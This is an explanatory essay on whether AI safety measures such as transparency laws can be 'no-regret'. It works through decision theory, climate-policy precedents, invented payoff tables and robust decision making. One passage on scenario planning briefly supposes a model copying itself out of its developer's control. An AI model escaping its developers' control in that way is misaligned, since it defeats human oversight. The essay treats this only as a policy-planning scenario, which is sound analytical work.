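# Whether any AI safety policy can truly be no-regret

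## What people mean by a "no-regret" AI policy

A "no-regret" AI policy is a measure that its supporters expect to do good whether or not advanced AI ever threatens human survival. The usual examples are modest. They include rules that make AI companies publish their safety plans, legal protection for employees who report dangers, and public money for research on risks. Climate economists used the phrase long before anyone applied it to AI. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, regret has a stricter meaning.

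Lawmakers want such measures because the experts who advise them disagree widely. In a 2023 survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so some answers were far above the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found scenarios in which people lose control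 of AI systems only weakly plausible, but advised policymakers to treat that finding as a baseline for monitoring rather than an upper limit on the risk.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI may not improve, as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters rely on judgment because extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no tested theory. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a record of smaller impacts. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" (someone trained in prediction with a strong record) gave 0.38%. Few participants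 changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible." A reader commented that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

People who fear a catastrophe draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. The AI Futures Project, for example, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI races to superintelligence within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

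Legislatures have to decide what to do before this argument is settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described their position as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. A measure that both camps would vote for seems to avoid this dilemma.

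### The measures that carry the label

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a list of such measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, a transformative technology that will spread over decades and that people can keep under control. Since they might be wrong, they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience measures into four categories and call three of them "no regret."

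| Category | Examples | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society in general | Protecting the free press and equitable labor markets | No regret |
| Groundwork for technical defenses and policymaking | Funding research on AI risks; transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems; technical expertise in government; international cooperation; AI literacy; trust within the AI community | No regret |
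| Interventions that help whatever the future of AI | Early warning systems; defenses against known AI risks; incentives for defenders to adopt AI; legal protection for researchers; reporting of adverse events; whistleblower protection | No regret |
| Interventions that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control | Competition, including open model releases; wide availability of AI for defense; several regulators instead of one | Pursue cautiously, and prepare to change course |

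Open model releases sit in the last row because their effect depends on who is right about AI. In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model. If AI remains a tool, openness spreads power: defenders get capable systems, no one company dominates, and a flaw in one model does not affect every product on the market. If a model could escape human control, the same release would give it to far more people than any government could monitor, and nobody could take it back. Limiting who may build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI remains a tool, it would concentrate the market in a few firms.

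Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that compromise between the camps would work, because openness policies that protect against one danger worsen the other. They saw nothing to compromise about on transparency, since it reduces risk either way.

Decision theorists call each way things may turn out a "state of the world." The table sorts measures by whether they help in each of two states, one where AI stays controllable and one where it may escape control. It does not account for how much the measures cost or how much they help, so protecting equitable labor markets, an enormous and divisive undertaking in any country, has the same label as a whistleblower statute.

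People with very different AI forecasts support many of the policies on the list. In November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. The three gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet all five endorsed mandatory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, legal safe harbors for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. They introduced their policy agreements by describing many actions as "sensible in any possible future world."

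That is good evidence that people with opposed expectations can accept such measures, but weaker evidence that the measures are the best available, because the joint essay did not rank them against each other or against other things a government might do. Enthusiasm for resilience has not faded since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience the most neglected part of society's defenses against AI risks.

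### The phrase in climate policy

Climate economists, who also faced a possible disaster of disputed size, gave the phrase a precise meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined it in *No Regrets Options*, a passage of its Third Assessment Report (2001). A no-regrets option is a way of cutting greenhouse gas emissions that has negative net costs, meaning that its other benefits exceed its costs. By convention, those benefits exclude the climate damage avoided. Insulating a drafty house qualifies if it saves more on fuel than the work costs, even if the owner thinks global warming is harmless.

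In principle, the definition counts all the costs an option imposes on anyone, including side effects on people outside the transaction. But the IPCC noted that most costing studies had left out some of these external costs and some of the costs of putting a policy into effect. An option could therefore earn the label because some of its costs had not been counted.

The same passage mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must also, in hindsight, not have prevented an even better outcome, for example by locking people into a technology or by doing something irreversible. Suppose a household replaces an old gas boiler with an efficient new one. The purchase may pay for itself, and so meet the ordinary definition, but fail the broader one because it commits the household to gas for another fifteen years when a heat pump would have served it better. The IPCC noted that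 researchers on cutting emissions had not adopted the broader definition, and did not pursue it further itself.

Economists argued for years about whether no-regrets options existed at all, because it was unclear why nobody would already have taken a measure that saves money. The IPCC explained the dispute with a "production frontier," which shows the most economic output a country can produce for each level of emissions cuts, given its present resources and technology. A country on the frontier can cut emissions further only by giving up some output. A country below it can have more of one without losing any of the other, or more of both, because it is wasting something when firms lack information, prices are distorted, or regulation is poor.

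A free gain is therefore possible only where there is waste. The two main kinds of cost study started from opposite assumptions about whether there was any. "Bottom-up" studies, which looked at particular industries and equipment, mostly assumed that the economy was inefficient, and they sometimes found emissions cuts that paid for themselves. "Top-down" studies assumed an efficient economy, so in their results every cut cost something. The IPCC added that a free gain also requires a policy that costs less than the waste it removes, and a government that decides to use it.

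The argument applies to AI policy with little change. A measure can remove waste in one place while drawing on a resource that is already in full use elsewhere. Whistleblower protection, for example, addresses a plausible kind of waste. An engineer who knows that a system is dangerous keeps quiet for fear of dismissal, so the knowledge never reaches anyone who could act on it. Protecting the engineer might recover that knowledge with little effort. But passing the protection also takes committee hearings, negotiation and legislative staff time, and there may be no waste in any of those. If the committee spends a month on the bill that it would otherwise have spent on something equally good, that other work is lost.

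### A weak sense and a strict one

When people call an AI measure no-regret, they may be making either of two claims. In the weak sense, the measure is better than doing nothing, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. In the strict sense, no other use of the same resources would have done better, whichever view turns out to be right. (The strict sense is the one that matches regret as decision theorists define it, the shortfall from the best available option.)

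Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives a clear example of the weak sense. Bullock recommends whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates as steps that would raise security "without any significant cost to innovation." Bullock argues that someone who wants much stricter regulation will find the package too small but should still prefer it to the status quo. Bullock also acknowledges the libertarian worry that a government with new capacity to regulate will start imagining reasons to use it, and does not promise that the government won't abuse the power. A person who weighs that worry heavily enough could still prefer doing nothing.

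The strict sense brings in opportunity cost, the value of the best thing given up when someone uses a scarce resource. Money is the familiar case, but a transparency rule costs the treasury little, and three other resources matter more:

- Political capital is the support, goodwill and credibility that a politician or movement can draw on to pass a measure.
- A legislative window is a limited period in which a law on a subject can pass.
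- Regulator attention is the staff time and expertise that an agency has for reading, judging and enforcing.

None of the three appears in a budget, so they are easy to overlook, but they are real. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that the bodies overseeing AI must divide limited resources among several kinds of risk, and they already do so differently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests the most capable models, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate.

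The strict sense resembles the broader definition that climate researchers did not use, and people in AI policy also worry about lock-in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that policymakers' early choices can create lasting path dependencies, which constrain later choices. The report took this as a reason to build safety in early, but it is equally a reason to choose early measures carefully. The strict sense also covers more than lock-in, because a law with no permanent effects can still take up the months in which a better one might have passed.

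Frontier transparency laws are the measure that comes up most often in this debate. They require the developers of the most capable AI models to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that California, New York and Illinois have transparency laws for AI developers. Congress is considering national rules. Companies have asked for a single federal requirement in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The Republican and Democratic sponsors of one draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that many of the state efforts were serious work but that AI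 risks "don't stop at state lines." Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. To be no-regret, a federal transparency law that did this would have to be better than the state laws it removed, not just better than having no law.

In machine learning, "no-regret" has a different meaning. It describes a method for making the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as which advertisement to show. The method may choose badly at first, but its average regret per decision, measured against the best single choice in hindsight, shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows. Because this guarantee applies to long runs of decisions, and Congress does not pass many AI laws and learn from each, it offers little assurance about any one law.

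Suppose a senator has to decide whether to back a federal transparency bill this spring. The alternative might be no law, the existing state laws, or a bill requiring independent audits that would need the same hearings and votes. The transparency bill could easily be better than no law and worse than the audit bill, so no one can judge whether it is no-regret without knowing which alternative it is being compared with.

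## When a policy has no regret: payoffs, alternatives and a worked example

To work out whether a policy has any regret, an analyst needs a list of options, a list of states of the world, and a number for how good each option would be in each state. Decision theorists write that number as v(a, s), the value of option a in state s. The regret of option a in state s is then:

r(a, s) = (max over b of v(b, s)) − v(a, s)

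Here b runs over every option on the list, including a itself. Regret is the value of the best option in that state minus the value of the option chosen. It is never negative, and it is zero when no other option on the list would have done better.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Leonard Savage preferred to call this quantity "loss". He thought "regret" was too emotional and might suggest that someone who chose badly must eventually find out. People often don't find out. A country that passes a transparency law and never tries anything stricter may never learn what a stricter law would have achieved, but the shortfall is just as large.

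### Zero regret and dominance

If an option has zero regret in a state, no option on the list is better in that state. An option with zero regret in every state therefore does at least as well as every alternative in every state. Decision theorists say such an option dominates the others.

"No regret" is a much stronger claim than "better than doing nothing." Suppose there are four options, including doing nothing, and two possible states. A measure beats inaction in both states if it wins two comparisons, but it has zero regret only if it wins or ties all six comparisons with the other three options across the two states. Each added option brings two more comparisons that the measure could lose.

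The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls it a "close to universally accepted prescription" that nobody should pick an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. This rule, known as dominance, usually leaves several options, each better than the others in some state. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes choosing among them as the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty. A policy with no regret in the strict sense would make that step unnecessary, because it would be the right choice on any view of the future. Such cases don't come up often, and lecture slides from cemmap, a British center for research on statistical methods, quote a textbook that calls situations with a single best decision rule "rare and uninteresting."

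### The sure-thing principle

Much of the appeal of no-regret arguments comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without waiting for the election. Savage knew of almost no other principle of choice that people accept so readily.

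The argument for a transparency law has the same form. The law would help whether AI stays controllable or may escape control, so a legislature can pass it without settling which is true.

Stated exactly, though, the sure-thing principle compares two acts, f and g. If a person would not prefer f to g whether they learned that some event had happened or that it had not, then they do not prefer f to g now. The businessman's two acts are buying the property and not buying it. Now suppose that the same money could instead buy a warehouse, which would be the best investment under a Republican, or a block of apartments, which would be the best under a Democrat. The original property still beats leaving the money in the bank, whoever wins, but the principle cannot rank the three investments because none of them is better than another in both cases. "It helps either way" is a good argument only for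 preferring a measure to doing nothing.

Savage used another example to separate acts from consequences. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. Owning a racket is not what finally matters to the buyer, who may end up with it on a shadeless beach while everyone else swims. Passing a law is an act in the same sense. Its worth depends on what happens afterwards, including what the legislature can no longer do.

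The principle also requires that the choice have no influence on which state occurs. Some AI policies aim to make a loss of control less likely, so the states have to describe what the technology is like rather than how events turn out. In one state, developers can keep advanced AI under control by ordinary means. In the other, it may escape control unless someone takes unusual measures. A law cannot change which of these is true, but it can change how much harm follows.

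### One slot and three measures

A hypothetical legislature has time to pass only one AI measure this session. It could pass a transparency law (T) or fund resilience (R), for example by strengthening hospital networks and emergency services. It could also introduce strict licensing (L), which would require a permit to train a very capable model, or do nothing.

The values below are invented. The units are arbitrary, and each value is relative to doing nothing in the same state.

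| Option | Value if AI is controllable | Value if AI may escape control | Regret if controllable | Regret if it may escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
| Transparency law (T) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 35 |
| Resilience funding (R) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| Strict licensing (L) | −50 | 40 | 56 | 0 |

The numbers reflect a common view of the three measures. Transparency does a little good in either state, and more if there is something dangerous to report. Resilience funding helps mostly against ordinary problems such as cyberattacks. Licensing does a lot of harm if AI is an ordinary technology, mainly because it holds back useful work, but it is very valuable if AI may escape control.

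The best available value is 6 if AI is controllable (from resilience funding, R) and 40 if it may escape (from licensing, L). Subtracting the transparency law's (T's) values of 2 and 5 gives regrets of 4 and 35. The law is no-regret in the weak sense, because it beats doing nothing in both states, but these regrets mean it is not no-regret in the strict sense. It is the only one of the three measures with regret in both states, since each of the others is the best choice in one of them.

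### What probabilities would recommend

An option that is never best in hindsight can still be the best choice beforehand, so comparing the options requires weighting the states by how likely they are. Let p be the probability that AI may escape control. The expected value of T is 2 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 2 + 3p. The expected values of R and L are 6 − 2p and −50 + 90p, respectively.

| Chance that AI may escape control | T | R | L | Best |
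|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 5.8 | −41 | R |
| 50% | 3.5 | 5.0 | −5 | R |
| 70% | 4.1 | 4.6 | 13 | L |
| 90% | 4.7 | 4.2 | 31 | L |

Resilience funding and licensing are equally good when 6 − 2p = −50 + 90p, which gives p = 56/92, or about 0.61. Resilience funding is best below that value, and licensing is best above it. Transparency is never the best choice, because it overtakes resilience funding only when p passes 0.8, and by then licensing is far ahead of both.

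This result depends on the particular numbers and does not count against moderate measures in general. If T were worth 5 and 30 instead of 2 and 5, its expected value at p = 0.5 would be 17.5, against 5 for R and −5 for L. T would then be the best choice for an undecided legislature, though still second best in each state. A compromise measure can be an excellent hedge, but only if it does fairly well in both states, not just better than nothing.

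### Choosing by the largest regret

Many people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, would not base a policy on any estimate of p. In 1951, Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that does not use probabilities. It selects the option whose largest possible regret, across all states, is smallest. Planners use it under the name "least worst regret," and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) mentions proposals to apply it to flood defenses, waste management and the siting of facilities.

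An older and simpler rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage thought it absurdly pessimistic and gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit for certain. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 units, through injury, if it is defective. A person who follows maximin replaces the ladder no matter how many tests suggest it is sound, because some chance of the injury always remains.

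An analyst who uses regret can also measure values relative to doing nothing, without deciding how bad a catastrophe would be overall. Suppose the state in which AI may escape control is 1,000 units worse than the other state, whatever the government does. Regret stays the same, because the 1,000 units are subtracted from both the best option and the chosen one. Using maximin would cause a serious problem for AI policy in this case, because the government would judge every option by that state alone, even if the options differed only slightly there.

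Minimax regret can favor bold action. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of the economic models used to weigh the costs of climate policy against its benefits. They found the best emissions path for each version, then tested every path against every version. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonization in 2050, nearly thirty years before the path that did best when every version counted equally. It cut emissions faster because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case.

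The AI example works the same way. Licensing loses under minimax regret because it costs 50 if AI is controllable, which gives it a maximum regret of 56. If it cost 28 instead, its maximum regret would be 34, the lowest on the list, and it would be the minimax regret choice.

### The choice depends on options nobody takes

With the original numbers, the maximum regrets are 35 for the transparency law (T), 36 for R, 56 for L and 40 for doing nothing. T is therefore the best choice under minimax regret, by one unit. This seems to vindicate T after it did poorly under expected value.

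If licensing is unavailable, perhaps because the legislature's lawyers have decided it would be unconstitutional, the best available value in the escape state falls from 40 to 5, and the regrets change.

| Option | Largest regret without L | Largest regret with L |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 40 |
| T | 4 | 35 |
| R | 1 | 36 |
| L | not available | 56 |

Without L, the rule picks resilience funding because its largest regret is 1, compared with 4 for transparency. When L is added, the rule picks transparency instead, even though L is not chosen and nothing about T or R has changed. Decision theorists call this menu dependence.

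This happens because the rule compares options only by their largest regret. Without L, T's largest regret is the 4 units by which it trails R if AI is controllable. Adding L raises the best possible result in the escape state so much that this state now determines the largest regret of both T and R. T is better by one unit in that state, and its 4-unit disadvantage in the other state no longer affects the choice. If the legislature compared the options two at a time by the same rule, R would beat doing nothing, T and L, so it loses only when all of them are on the list together.

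In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff described this pattern and called it a "very serious" objection to the rule, in a passage that Manski quotes. Chernoff felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Savage agreed that the behavior would look silly in a shopper, who would have to tell the butcher that he will take duck instead of chicken because there is goose today.

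Anderson and Zachary also worry that menu dependence lets people game a decision. When a planner picks among projects from several firms, a firm may be able to change the result by entering a project with no chance of winning. In the AI example, a lobbyist who preferred transparency to resilience funding could get a friendly legislator to introduce a drastic licensing bill. The bill wouldn't have to be as effective as L. If it cost 50 in the controllable state, any value above 8 and below 61 in the escape state would change the rule's choice from R to T.

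Defenders of the rule have several replies. Savage replied that nobody claims minimax regret finds the best option, only that it is a usable rule of thumb when "best" is too vague to apply. He also thought the odd behavior was natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after hearing that goose is available. A legislature is more like the committee than the shopper. If the two states stand for two factions, each sure of its own view of AI, minimax regret picks the measure that minimizes the disappointment of whichever faction is more disappointed. Once licensing becomes an option, the faction that fears a loss of control has much more to be disappointed about, so the compromise moves one unit toward that faction.

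Manski replies more directly that breaking Chernoff's condition matters only if it leads to worse outcomes. When minimax regret picks a single option, no other option on the menu dominates it. Here, neither R nor L beats T in both states. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that such a condition can't be judged without looking at the context of the decision.

Savage found minimax regret persuasive when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with the largest regrets of the serious alternatives. A person can then say, "the most I can lose is this," and a critic who recommends something else cannot say the same. This is a fair defense of the rule, but it gives the transparency law little support. R meets Savage's condition well when licensing is not an option, but T does not meet it when licensing is, because T's largest regret is 35 and R's is 36. By the 1972 edition,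 Savage listed minimax rules in his preface among the "ill-founded" devices of traditional statistics.

T's narrow win also depends on the legislature having to pick one measure outright. Savage's version of the rule let people choose by lot. If the legislature could draw lots, passing R with a probability of about 61% and L with a probability of about 39%, its expected regret would be about 22 in either state, well below 35, and it would never pass T. Real legislatures don't pass laws this way. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe a standard way to derive such choices by treating the decision as a game against an imaginary opponent who sets the probabilities of the states to make regret as large as possible. The rule's choice is the best response to those probabilities. So a person who adopts minimax regret to avoid using probabilities still ends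 up acting on probabilities that, as Lim and Park point out, need not match anything the person believes.

That hidden probability also depends on which options are compared. With only T, R and doing nothing, it is p = 0.80. Adding licensing lowers it to 0.61, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

### Which options belong on the menu

There are limits to how far someone can game the choice by adding options. Anderson and Zachary report a condition from the economist Jörg Stoye that minimax regret always meets: a new option that is best in no state cannot change the choice, unless the rule picks the new option itself. Proposing a weak commission worth 1 unit in each state would therefore not change the choice. If the menu already contains the best response to every state, adding options that fall short of those responses can't distort the result. The climate study's menu was built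 this way, since each of the study's 100 versions contributed the path that was best for that version.

For AI policy, the advice would be to put the best measure for each view of AI on the list and then calculate regret. The difficulty is that regret compares a measure with what was *available*, and people disagree about what is available. T's regrets change a great deal with the menu:

| What else the legislature could have done | T's regret if controllable | T's regret if AI may escape |
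|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, or R | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing, R or L | 4 | 35 |

In the first row, where no other AI measure could pass, the transparency law is no-regret in both the weak and the strict sense. A supporter who is sure of that assumption will call the law no-regret, and a critic who thinks licensing could have passed, as in the last row, will deny it. Each is right given their own assumption. Even if they agree about everything the law would do, they disagree about which measures could pass, and better forecasts of AI will not settle that.

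### Two slots

So far every measure has had to compete for a single slot. Suppose instead that the legislature has two, and that the effects of the measures simply add up. (They might not. Safety reports could make a licensing office more effective, or a licensing office could make public reports redundant.)

| Pair | Value if AI is controllable | Value if AI may escape control |
|---|---|---|
| T and R | 8 | 9 |
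| T and L | −48 | 45 |
| R and L | −44 | 44 |

If AI is controllable, the best pair of policies is transparency (T) and resilience funding (R), worth 8. If AI may escape control, the best pair is transparency and licensing (L), worth 45. T is in both pairs, so a legislature that passed T and R and later learned that AI may escape control would wish it had chosen L instead of R, but it would still want T. In this sense T has become no-regret, and people will disagree only about the second policy. Those who put p below 0.61 will want R and those who put it higher will want L, the same dividing line as before.

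Someone who must fill both slots at once and puts p between about 0.60 and 0.80 is a small exception, because R and L give them the highest expected payoff. At p = 0.7, R and L are worth 17.6, against 17.1 for T and L. This person is unsure enough to want the best measure for each state, which leaves no slot for T. Including T anyway always loses less than 1 unit. It loses nothing if the second slot can wait until the state is known, because the legislature can then pass T now and add whichever of R or L turns out to be right.

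### Charging for what a measure displaces

The same rule covers the one-slot and two-slot cases. A measure is no-regret in hindsight if, in every state, its own value is at least as large as the value it displaces by taking a slot. The displaced value in a given state is the most that the *other* measures could achieve with all the slots, minus the most they could achieve with one slot fewer.

| Slots | State | T's own value | Charge | Value after the charge |
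|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Controllable | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| One | May escape | 5 | 40 | −35 |
| Two | Controllable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two | May escape | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Three | Controllable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three | May escape | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With one slot, T's shortfalls of 4 and 35 are its regrets from the first table. With two slots, T displaces nothing useful if AI is controllable, because R already has a slot and nobody would want L. If AI may escape control, T takes the slot that R would have filled. This loses 4, slightly less than the 5 that T adds. With three slots, no measure displaces another in either state, so a measure only has to be better than nothing to be no-regret. Finding out how scarce slots are in a real legislature would take evidence beyond this arithmetic.

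A transparency law might also displace licensing only partially, making it less likely by easing the pressure to act. If AI may escape control, each percentage point off the chance of licensing lowers the payoff by 0.4 units, so a drop of 12.5 points cancels the law's 5-unit benefit. If AI is controllable, each point raises the payoff by half a unit, because licensing would have done harm. Two people could therefore agree that the law makes licensing less likely but disagree about whether that counts for or against it.

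The amount to subtract from T's payoff for using the slot also depends on who is deciding. A committee chair who controls the agenda could give the slot to any of the measures, so the chair should subtract the value of the best alternative. If an advocacy group, which doesn't control the agenda, drops its transparency bill, the slot will go to whatever the chair prefers, which may be a bill on farm subsidies. The group should subtract the value of whatever would have taken the slot, or nothing if the slot would have gone unused.

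## What makes a policy robust, and how that differs from no-regret

A strictly no-regret policy has to be the best option in every state of the world, and few policies are. Many analysts settle for a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many states of the world but doesn't have to be the best in any. "Acceptably well" has several meanings, though, and the one a legislature uses may change the law it passes.

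### Four meanings that can disagree

In one sense, a robust policy is the one with the best worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule selects policies this way. In the invented example, resilience funding is worth at least 4 units more than doing nothing in either state, a transparency law is worth at least 2 more, and strict licensing could lose 50. Maximin therefore selects resilience funding. It would do so even if licensing were impossible, because a policy's worst case doesn't depend on the other options.

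That result holds only if the legislature measures each option against doing nothing. If it compares overall outcomes instead, the choice depends on how much worse the escape state is than the other state, regardless of policy. If the gap is more than 2 units, maximin selects T, which does slightly more good in the escape state than R. If the gap is more than 55 units, maximin selects L (licensing). Anyone who thinks a loss of control would be a catastrophe will put the gap far above 55 units, so under maximin they would choose licensing.

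Satisficing judges options against a standard for "good enough" rather than by their worst case. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend choosing the option that meets such a standard under the widest set of circumstances. If the standard is 3 units above doing nothing, R meets it in both states, while T and L each meet it in only one. If the standard is lowered to 2, T also meets it in both states. If it is raised to 10, only L meets it, and only in one state.

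Both senses of no-regret are forms of satisficing, with the standard set at opposite extremes. The weak sense requires a policy to beat inaction, and the strict sense requires it to achieve the best available result in each state. Most standards that people would call robust fall between the two.

A third meaning of "robust" is that a policy's largest possible regret is small, which favors T if licensing is possible and R if it isn't. A fourth is that the policy keeps options open. If the legislature gets a second slot after learning which state it is in, starting with T leads to a total of 8 if AI is controllable and 45 if it may escape. Starting with R leads to 8 and 44. Starting with L leads to −44 and 45, assuming that nobody can undo the harm licensing does to an ordinary technology.

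| Meaning of "robust" | Choice if L is possible | Choice if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case, measured against doing nothing | R | R |
| Best worst case overall, if the escape state is 1,000 units worse | L | T |
| At least 3 units better than doing nothing in both states | R | R |
| Smallest largest regret | T | R |
| Keeping options open for a second slot | T | T or R |

Each of the three measures is robust in some sense.

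Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the fullest case for keeping options open in AI policy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate later. Their proposals include government testing of models before release, security standards for model weights, and legal definitions that an agency can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some governance. They also assume that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

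According to Winter and Bullock, the costs would fall on taxpayers rather than companies. They argue that so much is at stake that virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds, even marginally, is worth its cost. That is a good reason to spend money, but it doesn't help a legislature that has time for only one measure, because nearly every useful measure would meet that standard. The strategy also works only if there is enough time to use the options it preserves.

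### Looking for the futures that break a plan

Real policies face many more than two possible futures. Planners usually forecast the future and then look for the best response to it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two problems with this approach. People argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or they trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. The paper's alternative is Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at the research organization RAND that starts with a plan and identifies the conditions under which it would fail.

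1. The people responsible for the decision agree on their goals, list what they are unsure about, and propose a plan.
2. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make the plan fail.
4. They revise the plan, weigh what each revision protects against its cost or difficulty, and repeat the process until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

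A water agency in Southern California's Inland Empire used RDM to re-examine a plan it had written in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan under 200 sets of assumptions and counted it as failing if its total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. The analysts varied six factors, but costs were high only when three conditions coincided: much less rain, less of that rain soaking into the aquifers, and an unexpectedly large effect of the climate on imported water.

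The agency could then revise the plan for those conditions. Checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting whenever it passed a set limit, cut the number of failures to about 30. Adding more water recycling and storing surplus water for dry years cut it to 25. More immediate measures would have prevented nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out, so the agency settled for 25. That plan is robust but not no-regret, because in a wet future the agency may well wish it had spent less on recycling.

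*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether this kind of reasoning relies on probabilities after all. It might seem to in the water study, because counting failures gives each of the 200 futures the same weight, which looks a lot like treating them as equally likely. An analyst who added fifty rainy futures would make the original plan look better without learning anything about the climate. The paper also considers whether a planner has enough reason to stop at "good enough" instead of looking for the best option and counting robustness as one of its merits.

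AI policy has no equivalent of the water model, which uses rainfall to estimate outcomes in dollars, so Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses RDM's reasoning without its computer runs. The leading AI companies publish safety policies that describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on preventing harm within one company and neglect what everyone else should do when prevention fails. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control but couldn't improve itself any further, the developer, the cloud providers and the government would probably first discuss their responses during the emergency.

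The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file plans listing their triggers for action, their intended responses and the resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and for plans that interfered with each other. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing resources or government contracts, and those that failed to act on their own triggers might forfeit a bond. A minimal version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular drills.

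Mengesha acknowledges several ways the registry could fail. The library might leave out the scenario that actually happens, companies might file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and having plans on file might make everyone overconfident. The paper sets a modest standard for success, which is that where strong institutions don't exist, a scheme should measurably improve coordination over the status quo. A scheme that meets this standard is no-regret in the weak sense, but the same officials might still be able to do more good elsewhere.

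### Whether anyone can put a number on the risk

People favor robustness because they distrust the probabilities that ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs. Narayanan and Kapoor defended this distrust in a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that extinction by AI has no precedents and no tested theory, and argued that a forecaster's good record on other subjects can't make up for this.

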